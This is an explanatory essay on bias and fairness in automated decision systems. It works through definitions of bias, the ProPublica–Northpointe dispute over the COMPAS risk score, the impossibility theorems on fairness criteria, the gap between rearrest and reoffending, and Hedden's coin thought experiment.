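# Can a correct decision be programmed? Bias, context and fairness in automated decisions

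## What it means to call a decision biased

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes decisions about people or gives an official a score to help make them. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort job applicants, and courts use them to help decide who is jailed before trial. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, also list immigration detention, child-maltreatment screening, public health and welfare eligibility. Most of these systems find patterns in records of past cases that link the facts on file to the outcomes, then apply those patterns to new people.

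The complaint that an automated decision system treats some people worse than it should is usually called algorithmic bias. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces the worry to Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked on an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that computers helped large institutions preserve existing hierarchies. The worry reached a wide public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score commonly used in American criminal courts was biased against Black defendants.

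Calling a decision biased because it treated an applicant worse than it should have requires some idea of how the applicant should have been treated. The standard is easy to define for a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy, because the person on it has a true weight. It may be harder to define for decisions about loans, jail or university places, so anyone who wants to program a correct decision has to say first what that decision would be.

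### Deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as "deviation from a standard". An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from a statistical standard such as the true population value. A judgment is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm, and legally biased if it departs from what the law allows. Anyone who reports a bias has therefore assumed a correct output, even if they don't say what it is. Danks and London call the accusation alone "uninformative" because the listener doesn't learn which standard the system deviated from, how far it deviated, or whether the deviation was bad.

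Formal definitions have the same structure. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias in language models (the programs behind chatbots), counts a model as biased if, on some set of inputs, the distribution of its answers differs systematically from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". Somebody has to specify that reference distribution, because the mathematics only compares the two.

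The statistical, legal and moral standards can conflict within a single system. Suppose a lender's records show that women repay a little more often than men with the same income and credit history, and suppose the law forbids the lender to consider sex. A model that uses sex breaks the law, but it estimates repayment more accurately than a model that ignores sex, which rates women's chances of repaying too low and men's too high. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between two biases, and better engineering cannot remove it. People may also disagree about the moral standard, since one person may think that equal respect requires the lender to ignore sex and another may think that ignoring it is unfair to women who are careful borrowers. Danks and London also raise a harder case, in which sex is only a proxy, or stand-in, for a legitimate trait that is difficult to measure.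 They leave open whether using it would then be acceptable.

Data can be free of statistical bias and still be biased in a normative sense. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this would be true even of perfectly measured crime data, because crime rates reflect social conditions and the way a society defines crime. Danks and London give the reverse case, a health-care system whose designers deliberately introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. The designers train the system on unrepresentative data so that it will not perpetuate an unjust allocation.

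Even in the statistical sense, whether a system is biased depends on how it will be used. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic may match Pittsburgh driving very well, but it is biased if its makers plan to sell it across the United States.

Philosophers disagree about whether every systematic departure from a standard counts as bias. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly defends the view that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the example of a basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call, equally often against both teams. This referee systematically departs from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since in everyday speech bias means favouring one side. That is probably why most statistical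 tests for bias compare groups instead of just counting mistakes.

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, offers a rival account that defines bias without reference to a norm. On this functional view, a bias is any assumption, not itself evidence, that takes a reasoner from incomplete evidence to one conclusion among many. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not settle on any reading of a shaded image. Learning programs also need such assumptions, so on this view removing all bias would make learning impossible. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a neutral sense of the word, and Kelly replied to both critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). The dispute matters less than it might seem to the charge that a decision was unfairly biased, because Johnson grants that the functional view needs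 a further theory to tell good biases from bad ones, and that theory reintroduces a norm.

### Where a bias comes from

The most widely used classification of biases by origin comes from *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996). In Stinson's summary (*Fuck the Algorithm*, 2025), preexisting bias exists in society or in the designers' conscious or unconscious attitudes before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, such as a screen too small to show every option or a clumsy formalisation of an ambiguous concept. Emergent bias appears once people use the finished system, for instance when it gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

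Real cases do not always fit one category of bias. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected jolts during car journeys and reported them so that a city could send road crews to the bumps. Smartphones were more common in richer neighbourhoods, so those neighbourhoods reported more bumps. Stinson finds it hard to say whether the fault lay in the prior inequality, the reliance on a particular device, or a mismatch between the users the designers expected and the ones they got. Stinson therefore prefers to ask separately at what stage the bias entered and who, if anyone, is to blame.

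Stinson's best example involves hardly any technology. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited longest. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson had also once supervised an exam where alphabetical sorting put about 80 students with Z surnames, nearly all of them Asian, in one room. Nobody was worse off, because the room was as good as the others. The rule was the same in both cases, but the context differed. Context here means the facts about the people, the institution, the history and the situation that a system's inputs and target leave out. In the school case, those facts were a shortage of teachers and the uneven spread of surnames across ethnic groups. Fixing the data, which is the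 common advice, would not have helped because the children's names were already correct. Drawing names by lot would have helped, and the boards could have done it without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

### The parts of a decision system

Examining the parts of a more complicated system helps show where a standard enters it. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use the example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed.

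The target is the quantity the builders want the system to predict or decide. "Success" is not a quantity, so someone has to choose a measure of it, such as first-year grades, second-year grades or salary after graduation. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades, and a university that uses the first-year model for admissions will turn more of them away.

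The label is the recorded value that stands for the target in the data. If the university's records contain lecturers' informal impressions of students, a model trained on the records will predict those impressions. Some labels are missing because past decisions prevented the outcomes they would have recorded. An applicant the university rejected never earned grades there, and a defendant in jail cannot be rearrested.

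The ground truth is the set of labels that a program's builders treat as correct in training and testing. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, describes a ground truth for face detection that contains 32,203 photographs. For each photograph, one person drew boxes around the faces and two others checked them, so under this ground truth a program that draws different boxes is wrong by definition. Jaton argues that without some outside reference of this kind, the program would have nothing to learn and its builders could not measure how well it had learned.

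The inputs are the facts about each person that the system receives at the time of the decision. The system uses them to compute a score, usually an estimate of the chance that the person has or will have the outcome. The threshold is the score above which the system or an official acts, and the action is what then happens to the person.

What counts as correct depends on the kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts a phone that unlocks for its owner's face with a tool that predicts reoffending. The person holding the phone either is or isn't its owner, so the decision to unlock or stay locked is right or wrong when it is made. A reoffending score of 0.7 is accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even though the other three do not.

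### From a prediction to a decision

A prediction changes nothing until someone adopts a rule for using it. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that fairness is a question about that rule, not about the prediction. For example, a university can use a low score from the student model to refuse a student admission or to offer tutoring. The prediction is equally accurate either way, but refusal harms the student and tutoring helps.

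The threshold shows precisely how deciding differs from predicting. Let *p* be the chance that a person has the outcome, *a* the harm of flagging someone wrongly and *b* the harm of missing someone. Flagging the person has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and leaving the person alone has an expected harm of *p* × *b*. Flagging therefore does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). This threshold is 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, and 0.8 if the reverse is true. A person with a score of 0.5 would be flagged under the first threshold but not the second. The ratio of *a* to *b* can't be found in any record of past outcomes, because it is a judgment about how much each kind of harm matters.

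It also matters whose gains and losses are counted. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) separates those of the decision maker from those of the people affected by the decision, and argues that a judgment of fairness needs both. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that all mistakes of the same type should be given equal weight, as they are in the usual calculation, because refusing someone a loan for education probably does more harm than refusing a loan of similar size for a holiday home.

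The list of actions a system can recommend also matters. A system limited to release, bail or detention cannot recommend paying a defendant's bus fare to court or texting a reminder of the date, though either might prevent the missed appearance that the score predicts. Even if a statistical test shows that the system distributes detention evenly, it doesn't show that detention should have been an option.

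### Errors and group criteria in one table

Take an invented group of 100 people, 50 of whom have the outcome. The system flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 50%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, which is 20 of 50, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, which is also 20 of 50, or 40%. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is 30 of 50, or 60%.

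Writers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this table both are 40%, but only because 50 people lack the outcome and 50 people were flagged. If a system flagged 40 people, 30 of them correctly, its false positive rate would be 10 in 50 (20%), while 10 in 40 of its flags (25%) would be wrong.

A fairness criterion is a proposed test, usually statistical, of whether a system treats groups or individuals fairly. Suppose a system flags half of one group, its false positive and false negative rates are both 40%, and 60% of the people it flags have the outcome. For a second group, selection-rate parity requires the system to flag half of the people, whatever the group's base rate. Error-rate balance requires both error rates to be 40% again. Equal predictive value requires that 60% of the people flagged have the outcome.

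Scores are calibrated if a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group. If the system gives each flagged person a score of 0.6 and everyone else 0.4, the scores match the first group exactly, because 30 of its 50 flagged people and 20 of its 50 others have the outcome. To be calibrated, the scores must also match the second group, so 60% of its flagged people and 40% of its others must have the outcome.

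Different criteria suit people in different positions. Mitchell and colleagues connect error-rate balance with the people being judged, such as a defendant who will not reoffend and wants the same chance of release as any other such defendant. Predictive value suits the official, who knows the score but not yet the outcome. Selection-rate parity appeals to people who distrust the labels, because it is the only one of these criteria that does not use them. The others inherit any flaws in the label. If the label is rearrest, some of the 20 "false positives" may have committed crimes that the police never discovered. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot in general satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance, so choosing a criterion is another way of choosing a standard.

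Measured error rates are less precise for small groups. A false positive rate of 40% among 50 people is compatible with a long-run rate of roughly 26% to 54%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors who compare single figures against a fixed limit will raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

Birhane reports that some scholars distrust the word "bias" altogether, because it is abstract enough to make discrimination look like a technical accident for which nobody is responsible. The objection is fair when a critic calls a decision biased and says nothing more. A critic can make the charge more useful by answering four questions: what the builders of the system treated as the correct answer, who chose it, which facts about the people and their situation that choice left out, and whether anyone could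 have written those facts into the program.

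## The COMPAS risk score and the fairness measures that conflict

In 2016, ProPublica investigated COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), risk-scoring software developed by a private company named Northpointe, now equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

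Outsiders don't know the exact formula. ProPublica reported that the scores came from 137 questions, some answered by defendants and some filled in from criminal records. It also reported that Northpointe would disclose only the basics, such as the use of education and employment. The company, renamed equivant, later disputed the number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

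According to Northpointe's published guide for practitioners, the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". A misdemeanour is a minor crime, so shoplifting and armed robbery count equally.

### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then searched court records up to April 2016 for new charges, matching people by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in just under 4%.

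ProPublica used a new arrest within two years as its label, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It treated any medium or high score as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in those scores than in low ones. The table gives ProPublica's counts for the Black and white defendants with enough follow-up.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
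|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Both kinds of mistake COMPAS made favoured white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had given a low score to 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones.

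Differences in age and criminal record do not fully explain the gap between Black and white defendants. Using the same data, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. She also found a large gap in error rates at a threshold of 7, which is higher than the one ProPublica used and some critics considered too low.

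ProPublica made one real mistake, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. It applied a two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. The sample therefore contained too many people with new arrests, which raised the base rates and the predictive values. The mistake could not have affected the false positive rates, on which ProPublica's best-known finding rests, because those rates are calculated only from people without a new arrest.

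### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers answered that ProPublica had compared the wrong people. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be arrested again, and high scores predicted this about equally well for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. A separate team of criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reported that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed that they were approximately calibrated and that predictive values were similar for both groups at any threshold of 4 or above.

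Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had understated the score's accuracy by including people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had included them only in an analysis that takes time into account.

But the main dispute was over which total to divide the mistakes by. Both calculations used the same mistakes, the 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS flagged but who did not reoffend. For each racial group, ProPublica divided that number by all the defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided it by all the defendants who were flagged.

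### Why the two measures come apart

Chouldechova showed that even a better-designed score generally can't satisfy both sides when the groups have different base rates. The proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have the outcome. The system misses a share FNR of these, the false negative rate, and correctly flags the remaining *pN* × (1 − FNR). If PPV is the predictive value, then every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a predictive value of 0.6, for instance, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the outcome:

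FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a system has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both. In the first group, the system correctly flags 30 of the 50 people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, it correctly flags 18 of the 30 people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 12 of the 70 who don't, so its false positive rate is 17%.

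Nobody designed the system to treat the groups differently, and a flagged person is equally likely to have the outcome in either group. The false positive rates differ because the group with the higher base rate has more people to flag correctly and, since the same proportion of flags is wrong in both groups, more wrong flags too. That group also has fewer people without the outcome, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

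Designers can still choose which measure differs between the groups. One option is to keep the predictive values equal and cut the false positive rate in the 50% group to 17%. The system could then flag only about 13 of the 50 people in that group who have the outcome, a false negative rate of 74%. Chouldechova calculated that the same change to COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%.

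Another option is to equalise both error rates and let the predictive values differ. If both error rates were 40%, the system would flag 18 people correctly and 28 wrongly in the 30% group. A flagged person would then have a 39% chance of the outcome in that group and a 60% chance in the other. Chouldechova thinks that letting predictive values differ may be the best choice in some cases, and finds that even a small difference gives designers much more freedom over the error rates. One way to do this is to set a different threshold for each race, but a judge would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which raises legal problems.

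The identity explains why COMPAS had to have some imbalance, but the difference in base rates is only a partial defence of the imbalance it had. In ProPublica's table, the Black false positive rate is 1.9 times the white rate. The difference in base rates alone would make it 1.6 times as high. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants with new arrests than of the white defendants with new arrests, an effect partly offset by its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants.

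The imbalance matters most when a flag leads to punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not be arrested again, the average racial difference in sentence equals the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the sentences differ by ten months, COMPAS's error rates would give Black defendants in this group sentences about two months longer, on average, than those of their white counterparts. If a flag leads to help instead, as with some tools used to plan supervision after conviction, the same error rates would give Black defendants more of the help.

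### The general theorem

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
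- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores without a threshold. The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the group's average score for people without the outcome and *y* its average score for people with it. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). So *x* must equal 1 − *y* in a group with a base rate of 50%, and three-sevenths of 1 − *y* in a group with a base rate of 30%. The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups, and the only values that satisfy both equations are *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. This is perfect prediction,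 because everyone without the outcome has a score of 0 and everyone with it has a score of 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and calibration no longer conflicts with balance.

Neither exception helps much in practice. The conditions can be met when base rates are equal, but the simplest way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless to a judge. COMPAS cannot predict human behaviour perfectly. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the score ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Northpointe's own study reported 68%.

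Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if scores come close to meeting all three conditions, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect. A judge who estimated each defendant's risk by intuition would face the same conflict, because the proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced. The conflict would be harder to notice, though, since judges rarely write their estimates down.

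### Rearrest is not reoffending

Both results take the base rates as given. In Broward County these were rates of rearrest, but a court that wants to protect the public cares about crime, and the two can differ a lot. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending may have committed crimes without being caught. Rearrest can also overcount crime, because police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing.

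Using rearrests to measure reoffending distorts comparisons between groups more when police miss offenders at different rates in each group. Suppose 60 people in each of two groups of 100 reoffend, and police arrest 50 of them in the more heavily policed group and 30 in the other. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the worked example, although the groups behave identically. A score that is perfectly calibrated to rearrest would mislead a judge about reoffending, because a 50% chance of rearrest in the heavily policed group and a 30% chance in the other would both mean a 60% chance of reoffending.

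There is good evidence that something like this happens with drug offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites survey data in which Black Americans make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.

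Their case is weaker for violent crime. They argue that Black people have a higher arrest rate but a lower conviction rate, based on a comparison of FBI arrest data from 2015 with the racial make-up of felony convictions in 2006. Data from different years can't show what happened to the people arrested. They acknowledge that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested, so the true gap in base rates might be much smaller than the recorded one, or only a little smaller.

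Northpointe could perhaps have written part of the missing knowledge into COMPAS. Using convictions as the label would have removed some mistaken arrests but added any bias in the courts. Northpointe could also have relied on its separate score for violent crime, which is closer to what worries most judges. But arrests for violent crime are rare, and rare events are hard to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people whom that score flagged were arrested for a new violent crime within two years.

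Removing information from a model can sometimes help more than adding it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote an argument by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel about two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be rearrested but probably less likely to commit a crime, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record under heavier policing. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will rate residents of heavily policed areas as riskier, and so will rank people in the wrong order for risk of crime. Leaving the neighbourhood out makes the model worse at predicting arrests but can make it better at predicting crime.

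None of this accounts for unrecorded crimes. A designer can correct for them only by assuming how many there were in each group, and the result would depend heavily on that assumption.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many writers on COMPAS assume that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. A designer who has to equalise error rates between groups will usually predict rearrest less accurately than one who does not, and in a bail court some of the extra mistakes are crimes by people whom a judge released. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this reasoning relies too much on rearrest as a measure of crime. If arrest records exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores could make predictions of crime more accurate even while predictions of rearrest get worse.

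That argument is sound, though limited, and it would hold in the worked example of unequal policing. It is harder to say whether it holds for COMPAS.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai began by measuring the effect of race on 60,789 scores in the data that ProPublica released. They used three methods to compare Black people with similar people of other races. The first gives extra weight to under-represented people so that the groups have the same mix of ages and other traits. The second pairs similar people and discards those without a match. The third, a causal forest, builds many decision trees that sort people into similar sets, then compares scores within each set. By these methods, Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

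They call this a causal effect of race, but that holds only if they accounted for everything else that affects the score. They write that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status, and legal and custody status, with no count of prior arrests. Some of the 12% to 19% may therefore reflect longer criminal records. ProPublica and Chouldechova did adjust for prior offences and still found a gap, so the gap's existence is better established than its size.

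Next, they trained a standard statistical model on the same data. COMPAS had rated Black people high risk about 2.1 times as often as others, and the new model did so about 2.7 times as often. They conclude that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. But these data contained COMPAS's scores and, as they acknowledge, no record of who reoffended, so the new model was learning to imitate COMPAS. Its ratings were more unequal than COMPAS's, which doesn't show whether COMPAS itself amplified a bias in arrest records. A simpler explanation for the increase is rounding. If COMPAS rates 60% of a certain kind of defendant high risk, a model that must give them all the same answer will rate them all high risk.

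Finally, they imposed fairness constraints and checked the results against a second dataset that did record new arrests. One test required selection-rate parity, and the other required error-rate balance. The table below combines their counts for all races. (Their article uses "positive" for high risk in one place and for low risk in another. The counts make sense only if it means low risk, as in their conclusion.)

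| 1,244 people, 441 with a new arrest | Flagged as high risk | Flagged, new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity test, before constraint | 300 | 210 | 231 |
| Parity test, after constraint | 23 | 20 | 421 |
| Error-rate test, before constraint | 431 | 290 | 151 |
| Error-rate test, after constraint | 219 | 180 | 261 |

The parity result is poor evidence for Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's conclusion. The constrained model flags about 2% of Black people and 1% of everyone else, so it achieves parity by flagging almost nobody. It misses 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest. Missing them would be harmless only if nearly all of those arrests were ones that a court had no reason to prevent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that courts should care about violent crime and that many arrests are for lesser offences, so the idea isn't absurd. But ProPublica's data include violent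 arrests, and their paper doesn't report how well the constrained model predicts those.

The error-rate result is more persuasive. Among people who had no new arrest, the constraint reduced the share the model wrongly flagged from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others, though the rates were still unequal. Accuracy at predicting rearrest barely changed, falling from 76.5% to 75.9%.

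Accuracy held steady because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The constrained model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who were later arrested again. A designer could make a similar trade-off without a fairness constraint by raising the threshold. Whether the trade-off is good depends on how bad a wrongful flag is compared with a miss, but accuracy counts every mistake equally.

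Cofone and Khern-am-nuai admit that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little, and that the right amount depends on how biased arrests are, which nobody knows. They have shown that critics can't measure what society loses through fairness constraints just by counting lost accuracy in predicting rearrest, but they haven't shown that society loses nothing. They also make a more modest argument, which doesn't depend on the label, that several different models often predict an outcome about equally well, and some treat groups less unequally than others. A developer who looks for a fairer model may therefore find one that loses little or no accuracy.

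### Whom to detain

Philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires any of these criteria, but even a court that adopted one would not know whom to detain. A court that detains every defendant satisfies error-rate balance, because its false positive rate is 100% and its false negative rate is 0% in every group. A court that detains nobody also satisfies it, with the two rates reversed, and both courts satisfy selection-rate parity. Calibration limits what a score can mean but does not determine how high a score must be to justify detention.

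Better prediction does not settle the question either. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with the decisions of bail judges in New York City. They could see what happened only to the defendants whom judges had released. They dealt with this partly by relying on the almost random assignment of cases to judges. If strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, the outcomes of the extra people whom lenient judges release show what would have happened to some of those whom strict judges jail.

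In one simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, since that was the risk judges had to consider under New York law. The simulations also suggested that a court could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

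These are large improvements, and there is other evidence that judges predict badly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* covers a later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. But the same algorithm produced both simulated policies, so someone still has to decide whether to use the improvement to reduce crime, jail fewer people or do some of each.

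The usual way to decide is to compare the harm of the two mistakes. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Under the threshold formula, a ratio of 2.6 means flagging anyone whose risk is above 28%, and a ratio of 15 means flagging anyone above about 6%. So the published estimates alone would justify jailing very different numbers of people.

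Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure the harms more directly. They asked people to imagine themselves as a detainee and as a victim, and to say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled. The researchers explained in the online magazine Inquest that they avoided asking for sums of money because a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

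The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class, and were similar among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

These answers imply a much higher threshold than the cost ratios do. The usual formula counts detention as a harm only when the system has flagged the wrong person. Stevenson and Mayson count it as a harm for everyone detained, because American law presumes defendants innocent and forbids punishing them before trial. They consider detention justified only if the chance of a crime multiplied by the harm of that crime is greater than the harm of jail. If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, jailing someone for a month to prevent such an assault is justified only if the assault is practically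 certain.

COMPAS falls far short of that. In an earlier validation study that Stevenson and Mayson cite, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. By the median respondent's values, jailing them would do as much harm as 40 aggravated assaults. Many violent crimes never lead to an arrest, so the real risk may be higher, but even at 5% the court would have to jail 20 people to prevent one violent crime.

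The conclusion is strongest for assaults and weaker for the worst crimes. If someone thinks a murder is a thousand times as bad as a month in jail, a risk of one in a thousand would meet the test. The survey also leaves out the fear crime causes in a neighbourhood, the effects of jail on families and the cost of running jails. Stevenson and Mayson expect some of these to strengthen the case for detention and others to weaken it.

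The most serious objection is that many people don't think an arrested person's suffering should count as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts already discount it, which would help explain why American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day. They find the discount hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit it can seem right when there is credible evidence that the defendant has threatened someone. A programmer could write any of these values into COMPAS by changing one number, but someone with the authority to choose that number would have to do so first.

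In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people because of their risk would still mean locking them up for crimes they hadn't committed, and legal philosophers have long disputed whether a state that respects people as responsible agents may do that. Someone who thinks it may not would object to COMPAS however fairness was measured, even if its error rates were identical for every group.

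## A thought experiment with coins and the dispute over fairness criteria

Nobody knows what score each COMPAS defendant should have received, so when the scores fail a fairness test, it is hard to tell whether the scores or the test are at fault. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden avoided this problem by inventing a case in which everyone's correct score is known.

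Each person receives a biased coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A program has to predict whose coin will land heads. It gives each person the number on their coin's label as a score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden considers this program perfectly fair because it doesn't use the room, it uses the only relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

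Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, got heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, got tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, got heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, got tails | 7 | 6 |
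| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value of "heads" | 75% | 60% |
| Predictive value of "tails" | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

An auditor who saw only the percentages might well accuse the program of discriminating against room B. Error-rate balance, equal predictive value and selection-rate parity all fail. So do the two balance conditions from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. People who got heads had an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B, while people who got tails averaged 0.31 and 0.48. Of the eleven criteria from the literature that Hedden checks, only calibration within groups holds, since 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 got heads, 60% of those with 0.6 did, and so on.

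The impossibility results don't explain these failures, because the two rooms have equal base rates. The error rates differ because room A's coins are further from 50:50 and so easier to predict. The program could give room A the same error rates as room B only by predicting the less likely outcome for some people there. It would have to predict tails for more than a third of the people with 0.75 coins and heads for three in ten of the people with 0.125 coins. Wrong predictions in room A would double from four to eight, and nobody in room B would be better off.

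Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten criteria, because this program is fair yet violates all ten. The example can be unrealistic and still support this conclusion, since a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary.

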